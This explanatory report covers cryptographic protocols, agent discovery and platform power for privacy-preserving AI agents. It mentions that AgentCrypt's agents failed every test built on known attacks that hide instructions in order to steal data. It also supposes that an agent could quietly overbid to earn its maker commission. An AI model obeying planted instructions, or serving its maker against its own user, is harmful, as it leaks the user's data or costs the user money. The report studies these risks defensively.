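Someone who cannot read an encrypted message today can store it and try again when better computers exist. PSI based on Diffie-Hellman is vulnerable to this because a large quantum computer could work out Ana's secret number from the recorded messages, and then her whole calendar.

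Secret sharing is safer, because one server's piece of Ana's ranking reveals nothing on its own, even to a quantum computer. But an attacker who had recorded her connections to both servers could later decrypt the two pieces with a quantum computer and add them together. Text that she sends to a TEE could also be recorded and decrypted later.

Homomorphic encryption and the usual replacement for vulnerable encryption rely on lattice problems, such as recovering a key like Ana's 7 from many numbers that contain small errors. Both normally use structured lattices, in which a short repeating pattern generates the long key. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published two standards based on structured lattices, ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures, and it encourages organisations to switch to them. Agents can use ML-KEM to protect their connections, including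 those to TEEs, so that recordings made today are harder to decrypt later.

A weakness in structured lattices would affect homomorphic encryption more than ML-KEM. Practical homomorphic systems leave much more room for errors to grow during the calculation, which makes the key easier to find unless it is longer. A better attack might force designers to lengthen the keys further, slowing calculations that already take minutes per token. Using lattices without the repeating pattern would be safer but make the keys and calculations far larger.

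A server that calculates on Ana's encrypted text receives a copy that she can't make it delete. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer powerful enough to read her recorded messages, but her medical history could still affect her in twenty years. Ben's limit of 100, by contrast, will be worthless to anyone once he has bought a bicycle. Ana's agent should therefore leave the hospital out of the text and say only that she sometimes has bad days.

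## Can agents choose and run these protocols correctly themselves?

Ana and Ben probably wouldn't think of using PSI to arrange a meeting, and they couldn't do the arithmetic in their heads. Their agents can do the arithmetic, but somebody still has to choose a protocol that fits the task and make sure both sides run it correctly. The agents could work this out between themselves each time, or engineers could build the protocol into software beforehand so that the agents only have to start it.

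### Fifty problems that never name the method

In *Protocol Agent*, De Rossi (2026) tested how well language models can find a suitable method themselves in 50 everyday situations. In one, Bob tells Alice to send him her whole calendar so that he can pick a slot, but Alice wants to keep it private. In another, three friends want to split the cost of a trip in proportion to their incomes without disclosing them. The descriptions never name the method needed. The expected answers come from 21 families of methods, and three of the situations call for PSI.

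Copies of one model play all the people in a situation and have up to 15 turns to agree on a protocol. They can use a calculator for hashes, signatures and arithmetic with very large numbers. Another AI model, given the expected answer and a list of common mistakes, then gives five scores from 1 to 5, which De Rossi converts to a scale from 0 to 1. Each situation runs twice, so every model plays 100 matches.

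The seven untrained models in the table are all open-weight, which means that anyone can download them.

| What the score measures | Seven untrained models | DeepSeek V3.1 before training | DeepSeek V3.1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a suitable method | 0.62–0.82 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Persuading the other side to use it | 0.31–0.73 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Describing a complete procedure | 0.20–0.44 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
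| Using the calculator correctly | 0.36–0.68 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Security | 0.20–0.43 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.37–0.58 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The untrained models were much better at recognising a suitable method than at turning it into a secure procedure. De Rossi then trained four of them on about 9,300 examples, most from a ChatGPT model. A tenth of the training covered shortcuts that fail when the data are easy to guess, such as exchanging hashes of free hours.

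Training helped some models more than others. Qwen3 30B's overall score rose from 0.39 to 0.68, but gpt-oss-120b, which scored highest before training, rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. Three of the four trained models also got worse at using the calculator. De Rossi suggests that they learned to talk about protocols faster than they learned to carry them out.

The benchmark is easier than real life in some ways. Its rules require the models to name a cryptographic method at least once, so they know one is wanted, whereas a personal agent would have to think of using one unprompted. The models also don't have to run the whole protocol. The judge assesses the procedure they describe, and where a situation needs calculation, the rules require at least one result the judge can check.

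Running all of PSI this way would take many calls, because the calculator has no PSI function. If Ana and Ben each had 20 free hours, each agent would need 20 calls to hash its own hours, 20 to raise the hashes to its secret power and 20 to do the same to the other's numbers. That is 120 calls between them. The model would have to copy each long number into the next step, and one wrong digit could drop a shared hour from the result without any error message. Exchanging plain hashes would take only 40 calls, but it would expose both calendars. Ana would get the same answer, "Tuesday at two", either way, so she couldn't tell which method her agent had used.

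De Rossi names three limits of the study. The models negotiated with copies of themselves, which already knew a lot of cryptography, so the scores are weak evidence of how well they would persuade an agent that doesn't know much about it. Cryptography clearly suited every situation in the study, but its usefulness may be less obvious in real conversations. The study also left out the leading commercial models. They would probably score higher, but nobody appears to have published such a test of them by early December 2026.

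### Software that the model cannot bypass

AgentCrypt, the system that Karthikeyan and colleagues built at J.P. Morgan AI Research, leaves privacy to ordinary code, called a wrapper, that surrounds the model. It has three levels:

- Level 1 offers no protection and suits only public information, such as product details.
- Level 2 covers looking things up. The wrapper encrypts each item so that only people with the right role can read it.
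- Level 3 covers calculations. Apart from approved exceptions, only someone allowed to see every input can read the result.

In one Level 2 example, a manager named Alice asks for the salary of her employee Aron, but the agent fetches Aaron's by mistake. The wrapper encrypts the salary for Aaron's manager, so Alice receives a message she can't open.

Level 3 also prevents a subtler leak. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She is allowed to read either salary, but she could learn something about Charlie's pay from which one she gets. Because the calculation used Charlie's salary, the wrapper encrypts the answer so that she can't read it.

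In the security proof, an attacker can control everything the model writes but not the wrapper, so privacy doesn't depend on the model behaving well. This is why the system preserved privacy in every test, even when the agents made mistakes.

The agents' 84% success rate in those tests somewhat overstates their performance, because the 914 scenarios appear to include one set of 144 four times, once for each type of routine error. In the other 338, which cover attacks and longer exchanges, the agents were right about 63% of the time. They did worst in the situations where Ana and Ben would need them most. They correctly handled 10% of the 34 scenarios in which an agent might reveal private details while scheduling or negotiating, for example by explaining that a time is taken by a meeting with Dr. Smith. They failed all 12 scenarios based on two known attacks that use hidden instructions to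 steal data, and only the wrapper stopped the data from leaking.

The protection also depends on somebody labelling the data correctly beforehand. When Karthikeyan and colleagues removed labels and sent 120 queries about the unlabelled data, the system stopped every time without returning anything. But it can't detect a wrong label. If Ana's hospital appointment were labelled as an ordinary meeting, the wrapper would release it to anyone allowed to see such meetings.

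AgentCrypt also depends on a central key authority. It uses identity-based encryption, in which a role or an email address can serve as the public key. The authority produces the matching private keys from one master secret, so whoever holds that secret could decrypt everything. A bank can reasonably run such an authority for its own staff, but Ana and Ben would have to trust an outsider to run theirs.

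Level 3 normally calculates on readable data inside the wrapper and encrypts only the result. For data that the agent must never read, Karthikeyan and colleagues offer homomorphic encryption, but sorting 50 encrypted numbers took about 150 seconds on a machine with four virtual processors. Another homomorphic method was about ten times slower on 64 numbers.

### AP3 and the Agent2Agent standard

Silence Laboratories, a cybersecurity company in Singapore, designed the Agent Privacy-Preserving Protocol (AP3) for agents that belong to different organisations. It has given the protocol to Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust, a non-profit that hosts open standards (Bizouati-Kennedy 2026, *Banks Won't Hand Their Data to Another Bank's Agent*). AP3 extends Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard from Google for messages between agents.

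According to Silence Laboratories' *Architecture* and its *A2A Extension*, two agents would proceed as follows.

1. Ana's agent fetches the agent card of Ben's agent, a file that describes what the agent can do. AP3 adds the private calculations it supports and a description of the data it holds.
2. Ana's agent checks that the two agents support the same calculation and can take opposite roles in it.
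3. It sends a signed request that names the calculation, the participants and an expiry time, and includes a hash identifying each side's data.
4. Ben's agent checks the request, and the two agents exchange encrypted messages.
5. Ben's agent returns the result with proofs, which Ana's agent checks.

The language models only decide to start this process, and fixed code does the rest. Jay Prakash, the company's chief executive, told Bizouati-Kennedy that the agents handle the intent and the cryptography handles the secret.

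The card itself can leak information before any protocol starts. In the early documentation, it includes the number of entries in the data and when they last changed, so a card for Ben's calendar could reveal how many free hours he has. That documentation also allows only five kinds of data, which don't include calendars: blacklists, customer lists, transaction logs, product catalogues and supply-chain data.

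AP3's specification covers much more than its software does. Silence Laboratories' *Operations* describes PSI, private information retrieval and secure function evaluation. Private information retrieval lets an agent look something up in a database without the owner learning what it looked up. Secure function evaluation is two-party MPC, which the bicycle sale would need. The roadmap in LF Decentralized Trust Labs' *Agent Privacy Preserving Protocol (AP3)* begins with PSI and schedules private pricing and negotiation for the second phase, followed by work on formally verifying the protocol.

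As of 1 December 2026, version 1.2.3 of the software had only PSI in its AP3 function package. The released function checks one customer record against another company's sanctions list and tells the requesting agent whether there is a match. All four example programs in the AP3 package also use PSI.

The software has improved since version 1.0.0. AP3's *Agent Privacy-Preserving Protocol*, which describes that version, warned that the proof fields were placeholders and "not cryptographic proofs yet". PSI also ran from a ready-made binary, a machine-code program that is hard to inspect. Silence Laboratories' *Binaries* acknowledged that companies don't want to rely on such black boxes. The current version is in Python, so anyone can read it, and it uses a library for building real proofs.

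There is little evidence that anyone uses AP3. Silence Laboratories' *Introducing AP3* mentions design partners but describes no live deployment. Pande's (2026) *Silence Laboratories wins Accenture Tech Next Challenge 2026* announced that AP3 won a cybersecurity prize in August 2026. The digital-asset company BitGo uses a different Silence Laboratories product, its MPC software, to protect cryptocurrency keys. Prakash sees pasting sensitive data into prompts as AP3's main competitor, because it works and the leak goes unnoticed.

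### Finding one free hour in three ways

Each design would handle Ana and Ben's search for a shared hour differently.

| | Agents improvise | AgentCrypt | AP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the method | The agents, in conversation | Engineers, in advance | AP3's developers, in advance |
| What does the calculation | The model, one calculator call at a time | An approved tool inside the wrapper | Fixed code |
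| What both sides need beforehand | A calculator | Labelled data and a shared key authority | AP3 software |
| What Ana's agent learns | Whatever the agents agree to reveal | Whatever the approved tool allows | Whether Ben is free in each hour it checks |
| Likeliest failure | An insecure shortcut or a copying error | An answer that neither can open | One agent doesn't support AP3 |

AgentCrypt would need an approved tool for finding a shared hour, because its usual rule would keep the answer from both Ana and Ben. Even with that tool, the agent in the standard setup calculates on readable data, so one agent would need access to both calendars, and whoever ran it would be an orchestrator.

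AP3's released function could probably find a shared free hour if Ana's agent treated each of her free hours as a customer record and Ben's treated his free hours as the sanctions list. With 20 free hours, Ana's agent would run it 20 times and learn every free hour they share, whereas circuit PSI could return just one. Ben's agent would also have to count the runs, because 360 of them would reveal his availability for the whole month.

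Fixed software doesn't have to use cryptography. The scheduling programs that Zou and colleagues tested don't, but they reveal something to Ben's agent about when Ana is busy.

### What the model still has to decide

Fixed code depends on the inputs the model gives it. If Ana's agent overlooks an appointment and enters Thursday at four as free, PSI can run correctly and still return an hour that she can't make.

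*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found a similar gap in negotiations over A2A. The researchers turned classic negotiation protocols into rules for the agents' messages and added software that checked and repaired the messages. These structured protocols reliably raised the share of successful negotiations to 100%. But in an auction where honest bidding is the best strategy, one model bid honestly almost every time and the other hardly ever did. Even with perfect encryption, Ana could lose more money from a model that bids badly than from a leak.

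*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a design between improvised and fixed protocols. The parties agree on a contract that sets limits, and before each operation runs, software checks a proof that it respects them. The software doesn't need to know how the agent reasoned. In principle, Ana and Ben could agree that only one hour may be revealed and let their agents decide how to find it. But someone would have to state that limit precisely enough for a computer to check.

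The Protocol Agent scores suggest a simpler division of work, in which the model recognises that a task needs PSI and calls existing code to run it. This uses models for what they did best in the benchmark and avoids what they did worst. It would cover only tasks with existing code, and AP3 provides just one function, far short of the benchmark's 21 families.

Agents may be able to find such code themselves. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) studied 626 agents on Pilot Protocol, a network that encrypts messages between agents. Most ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and the study reports that they found, installed and joined Pilot Protocol without human direction. The evidence is limited because people set up a minority of the agents, and the network's records can't show which ones. Pilot Protocol protects messages only in transit, so the receiving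 agent can still read them in full.

Letting agents choose their own software creates another risk. A package labeled PSI could return the right hour and also send Ana's calendar to the package's author. Her agent would need a reliable way to check the code before running it, such as comparing its hash with the hash of a version that independent experts have reviewed.

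## How do agents find trustworthy counterparts without a central directory?

The protocols for matching and bargaining assume that Ana's agent already knows how to reach Ben's. If they are strangers, her agent has to find him among millions of people, most of whom don't want a bicycle. The easiest solution is for everyone to tell one company what they want, but that company would then hold much of the data the protocols were meant to hide.

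Leonard Foner of the MIT Media Lab explained in *Yenta* (1997) why it is difficult for agents to find each other without a central matcher. If agents contacted each other at random, each might have to ask every other agent on the network. A hierarchy would need someone at the top, and people's interests have no natural order. A central matcher avoids both problems, but a single break-in could expose everyone.

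### Yenta: referrals between agents

Foner's system, Yenta, introduced people with similar interests. Each user ran an agent that read the mail and files the user chose and turned them into lists of keywords, giving rare words more weight. The agent treated several documents with similar keywords as one interest.

In Yenta, a new agent first looked for others on its local network. If it found too few, it asked a start-up server for the addresses of agents that had recently come online, and as a last resort it asked its user (King 1998, *A Data Collection and Analysis System for Yenta*). The server stored agents' addresses but not users' interests.

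1. The two agents exchange interests, and each scores how similar the other's are to its own.
2. If a score passes a threshold, such as 0.9, Ana's agent adds Ben's to its list of contacts for that interest.
3. Ana's agent also asks for the interests of other agents that Ben's has met recently. It compares these with a looser threshold, such as 0.7.
4. It contacts the most promising of these agents and repeats the process, getting closer to a good match each time.

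Ana's agent never adds anyone to its contacts on Ben's word alone, because his information might be old or false.

Referrals expose Ana's interests, because Ben's agent passes them on to anyone who asks. Foner (1999), in *Political Artifacts and Personal Privacy*, describes how Yenta limited this exposure. Users went by pseudonyms, and each agent mixed other people's interests into its own list. If nine out of ten interests on Ana's list belong to others, a given interest has a 10% chance of being hers. An attacker with many agents could still meet Ana's agent repeatedly and see which interests always appeared. The agents also connected directly, so an eavesdropper could see who was in contact. Foner planned to hide this by sending each encrypted message to a group in which only one member could decrypt it.

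In simulations with up to 1,000 agents, those with the same interest found each other, and remembering more than about 35 recent contacts helped little. A real-world pilot at MIT had no more than 50 agents running at once, and Foner analysed 21 of them over about 25 days. They joined 89 groups, but one agent accounted for 50, so the other 20 averaged about two each. The software also wrongly treated email headers and signatures as interests.

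Foner intended to release Yenta more widely once it compared texts better. MIT Media Lab's undated project page, *Yenta*, lists deployment across the whole Internet as the goal, but there seems to be no published record of such a deployment.

Yenta also looked for people who were alike, but a seller needs to find a buyer. Foner saw the same problem with dating, where users would have to describe the partner they wanted.

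### Invitations, cards and registries

The simplest arrangement in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) requires an agent to know another agent's address in advance. Invitations work this way, including those that link the assistants of Instinct users who know each other. They suit Ana and Ben's search for a free hour, but they can't help Ana find a buyer she has never met.

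Under the Agent2Agent protocol, an agent can publish a card listing its skills at a standard address on a website, where any other agent can fetch it. The card may contain false claims, so *InterSAGE* (2026) would add a registry that confirms the agent's identity and checks that a signed document supports the listed skills. Other agents still have to know which website to visit. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (2026) proposes using the domain name system, which already translates website names into network addresses.

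A registry lets agents search by what others offer. De Rossi contrasts large companies' catalogues with open registries such as ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain that he co-wrote and says is gaining users. No company can quietly remove Ana's agent from a public blockchain, but she can't remove her old entries either. If her agent sold a bicycle, looked for a flatmate and rated a clinic's agent under one identity, anyone could connect all three activities.

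*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a more centralised design, tested on Alibaba Cloud. A registry checks that an agent's owner controls its internet domain. A central root then supplies the approved catalogue to several resolvers, which answer searches from their own copies. Searches don't need to reach the root, but whoever controls the catalogue decides which agents others can find.

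The agents can also store the directory themselves. *Usable Agent Discovery for Decentralized AI Systems* (Dazzi, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do this. In a structured network, each computer keeps part of the directory, and a search passes from one computer to the next until it reaches the right part. In a gossip network, computers keep swapping lists of contacts, much as Yenta's agents did. No company holds the whole directory, but strangers' computers handle the searches. Research on these designs doesn't always measure privacy. *Trade-offs in Decentralized Agentic AI Discovery Across the Compute Continuum* (2026), for example, compares them on success, traffic, delay and how well they cope when agents leave.

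### A relay that cannot read the message

*SS-ZKR* (Touheed, 2026) proposes a relay that forwards a request to a suitable agent without reading it.

1. The relay turns each Agent2Agent card into an embedding.
2. Ben's agent turns his request into an embedding too and adds random noise, so that the relay can't reconstruct the text.
3. It encrypts the request and attaches a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the noisy embedding comes from a request in a stated category, and that the encrypted message has the right format for that category.
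4. The relay checks the proof, finds the agent whose embedding is most similar and forwards the message.

The relay learns the category and which agent receives the message. If that agent sells only bicycles, this reveals what Ben wants. Touheed's guarantees also don't cover what the relay could infer from the timing and size of messages, or cases where it colludes with a malicious agent. Ben's agent must encrypt the request before the relay has chosen a recipient, but the design doesn't specify whose key it should use.

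Touheed has not built a prototype. He estimates that each proof would take 2 to 30 seconds, which is acceptable for a background search but too slow for live bargaining.

The noise is a more serious problem. With embeddings of 768 numbers and ε = 1, Touheed's formula gives the noisy embedding a similarity of only about 0.004 to the original, where 1 means identical. The noise also moves every agent's score up or down by about 0.036, so the relay would choose almost at random. Even at ε = 10, which is a very weak privacy guarantee, the similarity is only about 0.037. Touheed acknowledges that strict privacy makes routing less accurate. He suggests using shorter embeddings, and adding less noise between parties that trust each other, but the second option doesn't help Ana and Ben because they are strangers.

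### Looking up an entry in secret

Ben's agent could hide its search by downloading the whole directory. Private information retrieval (PIR), which Benny Chor and three colleagues introduced in 1995, hides it while transferring much less data. Suppose two servers hold the same four listings, each with a contact number: skis (31), bicycle (47), piano (52) and tent (18). Ben's agent wants the bicycle, which is entry 2.

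1. It flips a coin for each entry to pick a random set, and gets entries 1, 2 and 4.
2. It asks the first server for the total of these entries, which is 31 + 47 + 18 = 96.
3. It takes entry 2 out of the set and asks the second server for the total of entries 1 and 4, which is 49. If entry 2 had not been in the set, the agent would have added it.
4. It subtracts 49 from 96 and gets 47, the bicycle seller's number.

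Each server receives only a random set, which reveals nothing about the entry Ben wants. But if the servers compared their sets, they would find that only entry 2 differs.

This secrecy means a server can't go straight to the right entry. With a million one-kilobyte listings, each server would add up about half a gigabyte per lookup, while an ordinary directory would read one kilobyte. In this basic version, Ben's agent also sends each server 125 kilobytes, one bit per listing. Newer methods send much less.

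PIR can also work with one server instead of two independent ones if Ben's agent uses homomorphic encryption. The agent sends an encrypted 1 for the bicycle and an encrypted 0 for every other listing. The server multiplies each listing by its encrypted number and adds up the results, which gives 47 in encrypted form. This is slow because the server has to do encrypted arithmetic on the entire directory.

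To use private information retrieval (PIR), Ben's agent must know the position of the entry it wants, for example from an index that everyone downloads. PIR also protects only the person searching, so Ana's listing stays visible.

| How the agents meet | Who can see what Ana offers | Who can see what Ben wants |
|---|---|---|
| Yenta's referrals | Any agent that asks, mixed with other people's interests | The same |
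| Invitation | Ben, and any company that hosts the exchange | Ana, and the same company |
| Published card | Anyone with the address | Ana's host, which sees Ben's agent fetch the card |
| Company catalogue | The company and its users | The company |
| Public blockchain | Everyone, permanently | Whoever runs the search, unless Ben's agent has its own copy |
| Directory shared among agents | Computers that store or look up her entry | Computers that handle his search |
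| SS-ZKR | The relay | The relay sees the category and the recipient |
| PIR | The servers and anyone who looks | Nobody, if two servers keep their records apart |

### One person with thirty agents

None of these methods shows whether two agents belong to different people. In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many people to gain influence or information. Software agents make this easier because one person can run thirty of them at once.

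The attacks on stable matching that Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues describe rely on all the hosts colluding. Thirty real hosts are unlikely to do that, but one person could pose as all thirty. Each genuine host among them would make the attacks less reliable.

Foner described a similar attack on Yenta. An attacker could contact Ana's agent under a new name each time, until all the other people's interests it remembered came from the attacker. Any other interest on its list would then have to be Ana's own, so mixing in other people's interests would no longer protect her. He suggested accepting at most about 100 identities a month from each internet address, rather than one, which would have shut out people who shared a computer.

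Deposits make fake identities more expensive. If every agent had to put down a refundable 20, an attacker running thirty agents would tie up 600, which is too much trouble to get a bicycle for less. But the attacker loses the money only if someone can prove misconduct. Refusing to open a sealed bid leaves proof, whereas giving a series of false limits looks like changing one's mind. Somebody also has to hold the deposits and settle disputes.

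Ratings are easy to fake because one person can own thirty agents that praise each other. In Foner's Yenta system, users could write statements about themselves, such as "I will not send spam", and ask others to sign them. Another user could then look for a chain of signatures leading to someone they already knew, which fake agents could not easily produce. But each user stored their own statements, so Foner expected hardly any negative ones.

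### Proving one fact, or one person

An anonymous credential is a signed set of facts that the holder can prove one at a time. With a zero-knowledge proof, Ben's agent can show that he is over 21 without revealing his name or birthday. This alone doesn't stop a Sybil attack, because Ben can use the credential under thirty names if nobody can link two uses of it.

Blind signatures can limit how often each person takes part. De Rossi gives the example of tokens that people buy now and spend later without the issuer linking the two. Suppose a tenants' association gives each member one ticket a month, good for one flatmate search. The association signs tickets with a secret number, 7, and anyone can check its signatures with a public number, 3. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33.

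1. Ben's agent chooses 17 as its ticket number and 2 as a random disguise. It multiplies 17 by 2³ to get 136, which leaves 4, and sends the 4 to the association.
2. The association checks that Ben is a member who has not yet had a ticket this month. It signs by raising 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384 and leaves 16.
3. Ben's agent removes the disguise by dividing 16 by 2. The result, 8, is a valid signature on 17.
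4. Ben's agent gives the matching service 17 and 8. The service checks that 8³ = 512 leaves 17, and records ticket 17 as spent.

The association saw only the 4, which any other ticket could have produced with a different disguise, so it can't tell which ticket was Ben's, even if it shares records with the service. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits. The ticket also limits Ben's runs, since he can't get another by changing his name, though he could still buy Carla's.

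A service open to everyone needs proof of personhood, which shows that an agent acts for a real person who has not already enrolled. Issuers can check for duplicates with passports or with biometrics, such as the iris scans used by World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded.

After enrolling, Ben doesn't have to show who he is. His agent can hash a secret key together with the name of the service and use the result as his pseudonym. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the key belongs to some enrolled person. Ben gets the same pseudonym whenever he returns to the flatmate service, so the service can ban him. He gets a different one on every other service.

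### Anonymity, accountability and who issues the credentials

These methods force a choice between anonymity and accountability. Tickets that nobody can link hide Ben best, but nobody can ban him for what he did with an earlier one. A pseudonym allows bans but also builds up a record that might eventually identify him. Neither helps Ana much if Ben takes the bicycle and his payment bounces. Group signatures, which De Rossi suggests for anonymous reports by members of a group, would give her some recourse. Ben signs as an unnamed member, but a designated person can reveal who he is. Ben has to trust that person not to do so without good reason.

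Credential issuers have power too, because a dishonest issuer can invent people and any issuer can refuse a real one. Accepting several issuers helps people whom one has turned away, but it makes it harder to limit each person to one identity. If a flatmate service accepted credentials from a government, a bank and a university, Ben could join three times, using one from each. Foner thought that a company's human resources department could vouch for its staff, but the general public has no equivalent that everyone trusts.

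Identity systems for agents are also at an early stage. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) noted in *SAGA* that several designs had never been built or tested. Touheed cites a later experiment in which agents from different organisations identified themselves with signed credentials. The experiment also showed that language models are unreliable at managing the security steps, so fixed code should check the credentials and run the protocols.

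Without an issuer, Ana's agent has to rely on people she already knows. The only obvious defence Foner saw for an agent surrounded by fakes was to deal only with agents whose statements are signed by someone who is definitely not the attacker. He warned that this might leave the agent with nobody to talk to.

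## Does hiding the data reduce the power of the company in the middle?

MPC stopped Danisco from reading farmers' bids in the 2008 sugar-beet auction, but Danisco was still Denmark's only beet processor, so growers who disliked its terms had nowhere else to sell. Similarly, an orchestrator that arranged deals for Ana and Ben without seeing their data could still have power over them, because data is only one source of that power.

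### Five sources of power

| Source of power | What it lets the company do | What weakens it | What leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | See what people want and what they would pay | PSI, MPC, homomorphic encryption, TEEs | Encrypting messages between agents that the company itself hosts |
| The matching rule | Decide who gains most from a match | A published rule, proof that the service follows it, and rival services | Hiding the inputs |
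| Being the default | Keep people who would like to leave, because everyone they deal with is there | Interoperability, which lets people on different services deal with each other | All the cryptographic methods, if only one service uses them |
| Supplying the model | Influence what an agent recommends or accepts | A model that the user chooses and can run elsewhere | A TEE, which hides the data but doesn't change whose interests the model serves |
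| Identities and access | Refuse or ban people and their agents | Several issuers, or a legal right of access | Anonymous credentials, which hide who is using a service but can't make an issuer accept anyone |

A service that can't read any of the data still has power if it chooses the matching rule. Suppose Ben prefers Ana's room and Carla prefers Emil's, while Ana would rather have Carla and Emil would rather have Ben. If the seekers propose, Ben and Carla both get their first choice. If the hosts propose, Ana and Emil do. Both results are stable, and a service could produce either under MPC without seeing any rankings. If hosts pay its fees, it has a reason to let them propose.

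One company can have several of these powers at once. Meta supplies Muse, the Muse Spark model behind it, the machine it runs on, and WhatsApp, where people can give it instructions. Meta's planned confidential version of Muse would hide users' data from the company but change nothing else.

### How much can a broker earn without seeing the limits?

Economic theory gives a rough idea of what the data is worth to a middleman. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, a broker controls the only channel between buyer and seller but doesn't know the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. If both limits are on a scale from 0 to 100, the broker earns most by allowing a sale only when the buyer's limit is at least 50 above the seller's.

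A broker could set a rule that the buyer pays the seller's limit (the least they would accept) plus 50, and the seller receives the buyer's limit (the most they would pay) minus 50. If the seller's limit is 20 and the buyer's is 90, the buyer pays 70, the seller receives 40 and the broker keeps 30. Lying doesn't get anyone a better price, because neither person's price depends on their own limit. The agents could run this rule under secure multi-party computation (MPC), and the broker would still take its cut but learn only the gap between the limits, which it could work out from the cut.

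On a scale from 0 to 1, the broker keeps 1 − *d* when the gap is *d*. Gaps have a probability density of 1 − *d*, so its expected profit is

∫_{1/2}¹ (1 − *d*)² d*d* = 1/24

A broker that could see both limits would charge every buyer the most they would pay and give every seller the least they would accept, earning the whole possible gain of 1/6. The table shows these results converted back to the scale from 0 to 100 and averaged over all possible limits.

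| Arrangement | Broker's profit | Gain to buyer and seller together | Gain lost because sales don't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broker sees both limits | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| The broker sees neither limit | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Buyer and seller bargain directly | 0 | 14.1 | 2.6 |

Hiding the limits cuts the broker's profit by three quarters. But the buyer and seller still get less than a third of what they would get by bargaining directly, and half of the possible gain is lost. The broker still profits because it controls the only channel, and encryption doesn't create a second one. Few real companies have such complete control, so the figures describe an extreme case.

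### Agents controlled by users or by platforms

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues for changing who controls the agents. It notes that a lawyer represents one side, whereas a matchmaker goes between two. It describes today's large platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves and decide what the two sides can do. For example, eBay detects and blocks users' attempts to exchange contact details. A "platform agent" would extend this power because it would work for the company while knowing its user as well as a close friend does.

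An "agent advocate" would act only for its user and run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud. Ana's and Ben's advocates could deal with each other directly. They would still need a service to introduce them, but they could watch that service for abuse and easily switch to a better one. An advocate could also create a group chat across several messaging apps, which would make it easier to leave the most popular one. This plan addresses the default and the model as well as the data.

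Kapoor and colleagues ask governments to fund computing power and open AI models, support open standards, and stop platforms from shutting advocates out. They concede that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that many earlier attempts to decentralise digital services failed. Companies that sell advocates would also be tempted to turn them into platform agents later.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, predict that large platforms will act against AI agents. Google earned $264 billion from advertising in 2024, and an agent that fetches an answer for its user skips the advertisements. A platform can build its own agent, but that agent can't easily work on other companies' services. It can charge for the interfaces that software uses, but some agents avoid these interfaces by clicking and typing on the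 screen as a person would. Lin and colleagues therefore expect some platforms to consider sabotage, such as screen elements designed to confuse agents, though they do not endorse it.

Amazon and Meta have both since tried to keep rival agents out, though with technical blocks, fees and a lawsuit instead of sabotage. Lin and colleagues also expect the makers of successful agents to become gatekeepers between people and sellers themselves, because sellers will pay them for better placement.

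Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may also serve "shadow principals". The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* warns that an agent may know more than the seller about what its user would pay. Ben's agent knows his limit of 100 before any protocol starts. If the agent's maker earned a 10% commission from sellers, it would make 9 on a sale at 90 but 8 on a sale at 80. The agent could bid more than it needed to, and MPC would hide the bid from everyone who might have noticed that it was too high.

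### Who may act in Ana's account?

User-controlled agents can do little if websites refuse to let them in. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask whether a person who may do something in an account by hand may also have an agent do it. They define a delegation right as having four limits:

- Ana can withdraw it at any time.
- The agent acts as her representative, and the account remains hers.
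- The agent can do only what she is already allowed to do.
- The right covers only how she uses her account, so it gives her no claim to the platform's data or a special interface.

Zhang and Xu compare three ways of assigning control. If the platform has control, it can protect its systems and other users, but it can also wait until a developer has invested and then demand a share of the earnings. Suppose adapting an agent to a marketplace costs 30 and lets the developer earn 50. If the marketplace can block the finished agent, it might demand half of the 50. A developer who expects this would not adapt the agent, because it would spend 30 and keep only 25, and the net gain of 20 would be lost.

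If users decide, developers have too little reason to prevent harm to others. This matters most in messaging, where Ana's account also contains what her friends wrote. Zhang and Xu use the dispute between WeChat and the Chinese AI assistant Doubao as an example. They prefer a third arrangement, in which a platform must admit any agent that meets verifiable standards for security, authorisation and data use, and may refuse the rest. Their simulations illustrate how this could reduce losses but don't estimate the effects in any real market. Whoever writes the standards or issues the certificates would gain some of the power the platform loses.

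A US appeals court considered a narrower question in August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, then sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against computer hacking. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival that undermined its advertising. A district court barred Perplexity's agents from the site in March 2026.

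In the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), three judges lifted that ban. The Comet browser runs on the user's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but only the browser contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. They said Amazon's reading of the law could make users criminally liable, and they found its evidence of harm to its customers and security weak. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

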